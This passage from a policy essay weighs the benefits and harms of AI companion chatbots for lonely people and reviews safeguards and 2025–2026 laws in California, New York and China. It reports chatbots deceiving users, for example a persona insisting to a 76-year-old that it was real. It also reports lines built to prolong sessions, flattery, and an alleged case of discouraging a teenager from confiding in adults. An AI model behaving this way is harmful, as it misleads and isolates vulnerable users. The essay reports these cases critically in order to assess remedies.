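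The signal argument applies to him indirectly. He can't go out to find company, but he can complain to his doctor, or to his daughter on the phone, and they can arrange some. If the chatbot keeps him content and he stops complaining, they may assume he is fine. Trials so far haven't settled whether a chatbot would make him less lonely. If it does, none of the four arguments is a good reason to take it away, but his daughter should keep asking who has been to see him.

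Suppose the user develops dementia and forgets that he is talking to a machine. Bloom would welcome the happiness the chatbot gives him. Sparrow holds that even a person with severe dementia benefits from other people's recognition, whether or not he is aware of it. That is a reason to send visitors, but it doesn't mean the user is better off without the chatbot when nobody comes.

A 14-year-old who has quarrelled with her best friend is in a very different position. She will see the friend in class on Monday, so she can repair the friendship, and her misery gives her a good reason to try. A chatbot that takes her side all evening could lead her to lose a friend who does care about her. The practice argument matters most here, because she is still learning how to apologise and how to stay friends with somebody who has annoyed her. Deception is a lesser danger, since she may well know that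 the chatbot is software.

Turkle would keep companion chatbots away from children altogether. That seems too strict if the girl uses one to work out what to say and then says it. She may also have classmates but no friends. If the others bully her, or if she has a secret that isn't safe to tell anyone at school, she has less to lose by confiding in a chatbot. But she will meet many new people over the next few years and will need to know how to get on with them.

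A founder who works alone mostly wants help with tasks such as drafting a contract, and the useful kind of relationship Danaher describes is enough for that. It helps less when the founder has a bad idea. A co-founder who has put her savings into the company will argue with him because she stands to lose them. A chatbot has no such stake, and he can tell it to stop criticizing him even if he first asked it to.

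The founder is unlikely to mistake his agents for people. Evan Ratliff felt lonely among his, so he could tell that he lacked human company. A founder who enjoyed his agents' company more might put off looking for a partner. But he is an adult who can find one whenever he likes, so his contentment should count for more than the girl's.

### When institutions provide the company

The widower lacks visitors partly because of money. If a cheap chatbot keeps him content, the public body or care home responsible for him has less reason to send someone to see him.

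Sparrow and Sparrow point out that a care home with labour-saving machines can either keep its staff and give residents better care, or look after the same residents with fewer staff. They expected most homes to cut staff, because staffing made up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high care needs.

In many homes, residents mainly talk to the people who clean their rooms, wash them and help them dress. They get company while being helped, as people do in an office, so the contact they lose may be with someone whose job isn't to keep them company.

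Danaher considers it fanciful that anyone would force older people to deal only with robots. He thinks it more likely that relatives will stay away because they find care unpleasant, and he thinks it would be unfair for a shrinking younger generation to provide all of it. He also argues that robots could improve human relationships, since a father who doesn't depend on his daughter to wash him can meet her on more equal terms. In a second essay for IEET, Danaher adds that automation might free care workers from dehumanising, assembly-line work, though he concedes that this argument leaves out the effect on the people they care for.

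His case is persuasive for machines that lift and wash people, but chatbots provide company instead. Robotics researchers hoped machines would take over mundane tasks and leave people more time to keep one another company. A chatbot can talk with a resident all afternoon but can't get her out of bed. A home that buys chatbots will still need staff to wash and dress residents, so the time it can most easily cut is the time staff spend talking with them.

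Sparrow and Sparrow wrote in 2006 that no robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Some people have now talked to the same chatbot for years, so replacing human company has become much more practical. But Sparrow and Sparrow's fear that machines would lead to cuts in care staff is a prediction based on care budgets. They didn't measure how much human contact residents had before and after a machine arrived.

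Turkle objects that money spent on AI for mental health could instead train professionals and rebuild community spaces. This is a fair point about public budgets, but it is less convincing about private investment in chatbots, since most of that money would probably never have gone to a community centre.

Care homes could ask residents what they prefer, and some may sincerely prefer a machine for certain things. Sparrow accepts that this might be true of bathing, which can be embarrassing with a human carer. But he warns that people choose from the options they have and then adapt to them, so residents' later contentment can't justify a decision to offer them nothing better.

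The wording of the question matters too. Sparrow and Sparrow think it is misleading to ask older people whether they would prefer a robot or no carer. They would instead offer a choice between robots and realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from a person or more public spending on care. They propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people would question robot researchers and their critics, then vote. They expect such a group to reject robots in most caring roles. Chatbots that can hold a real conversation might do better, especially with people who would rather not discuss intimate health problems with a stranger.

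A widower may have to choose this evening between a chatbot and no company at all. An official setting next year's budget for home visits can't use that lack of alternatives as an excuse, because the budget helps determine whether anyone visits him.

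## What safeguards exist, and do they work?

A company can change how its chatbot behaves much faster than a town can find more human company for its lonely residents. Since 2025 several companies have made such changes, some because new laws require it. Different safeguards address what users believe about the chatbot, how long they use it, what it tells them, who may use it, and what happens in a crisis or when the product closes. Researchers have tested few of them on real users, so much of the evidence is indirect.

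### Reminding users that it is a machine

Since 5 November 2025, New York has required companies that run AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must do this at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours if it continues, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

A notice that a chatbot is not human can only correct the belief that it is, and most users don't believe that. People who knew that Jessie was software still felt less lonely after talking to it. Thongbue Wongbandue, who was 76, did believe his chatbot was human, and a notice on his screen didn't change his mind because the persona kept telling him it was real. Stopping the persona from claiming that would have dealt with the problem more directly. From July 2027, California will require companies to take steps against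 such claims, but only for children. For adults, it requires a notice only if a "reasonable person" would mistake the chatbot for a human, which may not help someone who is misled because of an impairment.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study technology and health, argued in 2026 that reminding users a chatbot isn't human can do harm. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and a reminder won't put them off. Repeatedly hearing that their only listener isn't a person may hurt people who have no other support. In the worst case, a user in despair might start to think of leaving the human world to join the chatbot.

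The first part of this fits what users say about why they confide in chatbots. The rest is a hypothesis that a trial could test by randomly varying how often reminders appear and whether they interrupt a conversation about loneliness. Under New York's three-hour rule, the timing of reminders depends on elapsed time, so one may arrive just after the user has described a bereavement.

### Getting users to stop

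OpenAI began prompting ChatGPT users to take a break during long sessions in August 2025. California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires companies to show a similar prompt at least every three hours to users they know are minors, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

Few people talk to a chatbot for three hours without a pause. Participants in the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab averaged about five minutes a day. Even on Character.AI, average use is at most 93 minutes a day, according to *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a critical report for the consumer group Public Citizen. A prompt every three hours therefore reaches only the heaviest users, who may be the least likely to obey it. Allan Brooks spent about 14 hours a day on his supposed discovery, so he would have seen perhaps four prompts a day, and he could have dismissed them all.

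A second California law, SB 1119, limits children's use of companion chatbots. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the default limits are one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change them. Push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations are also off by default. The daily limit applies across all of one company's companion chatbots, but a child who reaches it can still open another company's app.

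The best-tested way to shorten a visit is to leave out lines that prolong it, such as Jessie's hint that it had one more thing to say. SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from discouraging breaks or suggesting that children need to come back often. Companies could drop such lines for all users, including adults, without checking ages or interrupting conversations.

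### Changing what the chatbot says

Some safeguards aim to make chatbots direct users towards other people. In October 2025 OpenAI published changes to how ChatGPT answers users who seem to rely on it emotionally. In one of its examples, a user prefers talking to AI over real people, and ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace those people. In OpenAI's automated tests of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of replies that met its standard rose from 50% to 97%.

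The replies improved greatly, but that doesn't show whether anyone called a friend. Sophie Rottenberg's chatbot urged her to seek help from people, and she still hid the worst from them. A company could ask consenting users a week later whether they had spoken to the person they mentioned. Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues measured a similar outcome in their experiment on difficult conversations.

Companies can also make the chatbot less like a companion. Novelli and colleagues argue that it should be a tool for supporting human relationships, not replacing them. They trace much of the risk to training that rewards replies for seeming warm and empathic. The best evidence for this proposal is the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which colder versions of the model left people less attached and did little harm to their well-being.

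Limits on romance are a stricter version of the same idea. For children, SB 1119 requires reasonable measures against simulated romantic interest, claims of a special understanding of the child, excessive flattery, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. It also covers attempts to discourage a child from confiding in a suitable adult. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT did something close to this. It is unknown whether such limits help children. Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 showed that limits can cause grief for adults who already have a romantic companion, at least when imposed without warning.

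### Checking who the user is

Character.AI made the most drastic change for minors. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. It limited them to two hours of chat a day until then, and afterwards offered them other features, such as interactive stories. OpenAI continued to let teenagers use ChatGPT but introduced parental controls in September 2025. These let a parent link accounts, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour and giving those who seemed to be under 18 a more restricted version.

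Parental controls depend on parents using them. Claypool cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which two-thirds of parents had "no idea" how their children were interacting with AI. SB 1119 partly solves this by making the strict settings the default, so they apply even if no parent opens the app.

Age-estimation software mistakes some adults for minors and some minors for adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the software correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 5% of the 900 adults. It would restrict 135 people, a third of them (45) adults, and would treat ten minors as adults. OpenAI lets adults correct such a mistake by submitting a selfie or an identity document.

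A company that declares its product to be for adults without checking users' ages risks a penalty, at least in Europe. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, five million euros in May 2025. Browning (2026) reports in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* that the authority objected to the lack of any age check and to Luka's handling of personal data.

None of this shows what children do when a company blocks them. Some may spend the time with friends, and others may confide in ChatGPT or lie about their age. Character.AI's ban would have been a good opportunity to find out, since all its young users lost the same feature at about the same time.

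### Referring users to help in a crisis

Crisis referral is the safeguard most clearly linked to human contact, because it is meant to move the user from a chatbot to a trained person. New York requires providers of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). SB 243 has a similar rule and also requires companies to publish their protocols.

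In a 2025 study, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each. None of the three directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but the chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. Companies have since replaced those models. The researchers also asked the questions one at a time, so they didn't test the long conversations in which OpenAI's safeguards can weaken.

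From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made. A high number could mean that the software detects distress well, that it mistakes the word "die" in a homework question for a sign of distress, or that the app attracts people in trouble. The number of users who contacted the helpline and got through would be more informative.

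California's SB 1119 allows a chatbot company to respond to a child's threat of self-harm without telling a parent. If the company finds a credible and imminent threat, it must notify the parent, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. Notifying the parent is an option only if the accounts are linked and doing so doesn't endanger the child. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes a stricter rule, reporting that a company will have to alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If the company learns that the child has seriously self-harmed or died because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable.

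### Giving notice before a companion disappears

Users of Soulmate had about a week to prepare for its closure, while Character.AI has given its users longer. On 12 October 2026 the company announced that it had filed for bankruptcy and might close the platform if nobody offered to keep it running. The notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), included instructions for exporting data and links to sources of support.

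On 2 December the company named a winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which offered over $32 million and plans to keep the platform open. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that existing users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, except those under 18, whose accounts and data will not transfer. A court hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

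Character.AI's notice offered the kind of practical help that Do and colleagues linked to smaller rises in loneliness. But an exported chat doesn't reply, so it may help people who want a keepsake or plan to rebuild the character elsewhere more than those who want to keep talking.

Keeping a companion going under a new owner also reduces its users' privacy, because the new owner needs their most personal conversations. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions on the treatment of user data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard contract offered to bidders contained none of them. The court could still add conditions when it rules on the sale.

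### Companies that refuse and companies that sell

In October 2026 Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told Arianna Huffington in an interview that AI romantic partners are "a terrible use of AI" and that "Claude can never be your manager or your therapist or your partner." Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei warns against AI girlfriends and boyfriends* that Amodei thinks social media has already replaced much face-to-face contact and that AI relationships would take people further from one another. She would prefer AI to take over repetitive or isolating tasks and leave people more time for family and friends.

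This is what she thinks Claude should be, but people also use it in other ways. Some use it for company, and some of Anthropic's own staff turn to it before their colleagues, so her hope that AI will leave people more time for one another is uncertain too.

Other companies sell companionship openly. Claypool cites a count of 337 revenue-earning companion products worldwide in 2025, more than a third of them released that year. Replika's website promises a companion that is "always on your side". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that AI friends could help people who feel they have too few friends. Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI, spoke of "billions of lonely people" and called this a "very, very cool problem". A partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that chatbots can be safer to confide in than people because they won't gossip about a user or vanish.

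These reasons have some merit, since some people do have too few friends and a chatbot does relieve loneliness for an evening. But a company that charges for companionship earns more if its customers stay lonely enough to keep paying. Replika's own research found that its heavy users often had serious troubles, such as bipolar disorder, a terminal illness or a divorce. The company considered becoming a mental health app but decided against it. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, cited the health and publicity risks of serving "people on the edge", though by the company's account many were already using the app.

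In the autumn of 2024, Luke Whiting and Max Ockner used Anthropic's Claude to run several personas on Instagram, including a maths tutor and a life coach. Users could chat for free up to a point, then had to pay a few dollars to continue. The most promising persona was Iris Winter, a tarot reader meant as entertainment. As thousands of messages came in, the partners saw that some users were close to homelessness, others mentioned self-harm, and a few wrote incessantly. They shut the bot down, according to Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe*.

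Whiting and Ockner had no large investors to answer to, which must have made the decision easier. They also had not set out to sell companionship. The legal definition of a companion matters a good deal, because a rule that covers only products advertised as companions would have missed a tarot reader.

### The law in December 2026

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities. The chatbot must give adaptive, human-like responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general-purpose assistant probably falls under the law if people use it both to draft reports and to talk about their troubles, because it isn't used only for productivity. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also reads the definition as covering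 systems capable of emotional interaction, whether or not their makers designed them for it. New York's definition covers systems *designed* to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, which gives the makers of general-purpose assistants more room to argue that their products are exempt.

| Measure | Who is covered | Main requirements | General-purpose assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Notice if users could be misled; suicide protocol; break prompts and limits on sexual content for known minors | Probably covered |
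| California, SB 1119 (main duties from July 2027) | Operators that allow users under 18; some duties apply to all operators | Time limits, no simulated romance, risk assessments, independent audits | Probably covered (same definition) |
| New York (in force since November 2025) | Operators of AI companions | Regular notice that it isn't human; crisis protocol | Arguable |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry (September 2025) | Seven companies | Answers about effects on children and how the companies test for them | Included |
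| China, draft rules (December 2025) | Providers of AI that imitates a human personality and engages users emotionally | Break prompts after two hours; human takeover in a suicidal crisis; protection for minors and older people | Covered where they engage users emotionally |

SB 243 allows anyone injured by a violation to sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Its successor, SB 1119, deletes the older law's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour prompt. GovBuddy notes that most Californian laws take effect on the following 1 January, but SB 1119's main replacement duties don't begin until July 2027. Unless another provision delays the deletion, children in California will have fewer protections in the first half of 2027 than they do now.

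New York's legislature also passed a bill on minors in June 2026, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) describes it as a ban on companion chatbots for users under 18. The official wording in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* refers to "features", which suggests that chatbots without those features could remain available to them. A bill passed by the legislature doesn't become law until the governor has acted on it.

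The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information. Such an inquiry can lead to a public report or later enforcement, but doesn't itself change how any chatbot behaves.

Congress has moved further on children's safety than on AI companionship for adults. The House passed a package of online safety measures in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some about chatbots, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

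Two Senate bills from that summer differ in scope. The SAFE KIDS Act addresses providers of AI chatbots in general, and its sponsor, John Curtis, cites children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a bill by Andy Kim and Jon Husted that addresses companion chatbots and would prohibit romantic interactions with children.

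McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to get key products exempted from state rules. OpenAI supported SB 1119. According to a California State Assembly committee, the bill builds on the framework of a ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had worked on together before dropping it in favour of ordinary legislation.

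China's draft came closest to regulating substitution itself. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, proposed banning providers from making the replacement of social interaction a design goal. The draft would also bar them from obstructing users who want to leave and from imitating the relatives of older users. The last rule would stop a company from giving an older widow an imitation of her late husband, even if she asked for one. The ban on the design goal may be easy to evade, because a company can say that it aimed only to entertain.

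### What the safeguards cost

Adults may reasonably ask why a law for children should affect them. SB 1119 lets companies either determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. If a company treats everyone as a child, a 50-year-old can't have a simulated husband on its app or talk for more than two hours a day unless the company knows she is an adult. Sara Megan Kay, who calls her Replika persona her husband, would then have to prove her age or give him up. That is a modest demand if proving one's age is easy and safe, so the autonomy objection depends partly on the privacy objection.

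Conversations with AI companions are unusually sensitive. In October 2024 the companion platform Muah.ai disclosed that a hacker had stolen a database of users' conversations, many of them sexually explicit, Browning reports. If a platform stored identity documents alongside such conversations, a thief could identify the users. The messaging company Discord disclosed in October 2025 that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

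California tries to reduce this risk by having phones and app stores pass on only an age bracket. The account holder enters the age when setting up the device, so the method reveals little about the user, but a child with a parent's old phone may count as an adult. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork of rules.

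The hardest objection to a ban is that some people would lose their only confidant. Claypool cites a survey of 1,000 young people in Britain by the charity Internet Matters. Of those who used AI companions, 12% did so because they had nobody else to speak to. Among vulnerable children, such as those with disabilities or special educational needs, the figure was 23%. Some of them may have overlooked a teacher or an aunt who would have listened, but a ban would not by itself help them find that person.

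A crisis line can't fill this gap, because most lonely children aren't in immediate danger. A school that blocks companion apps could pair pupils to text each other, under supervision, as Li and colleagues did with first-year students. This would cost little, and teachers could see within a few weeks whether the pairs were still talking.
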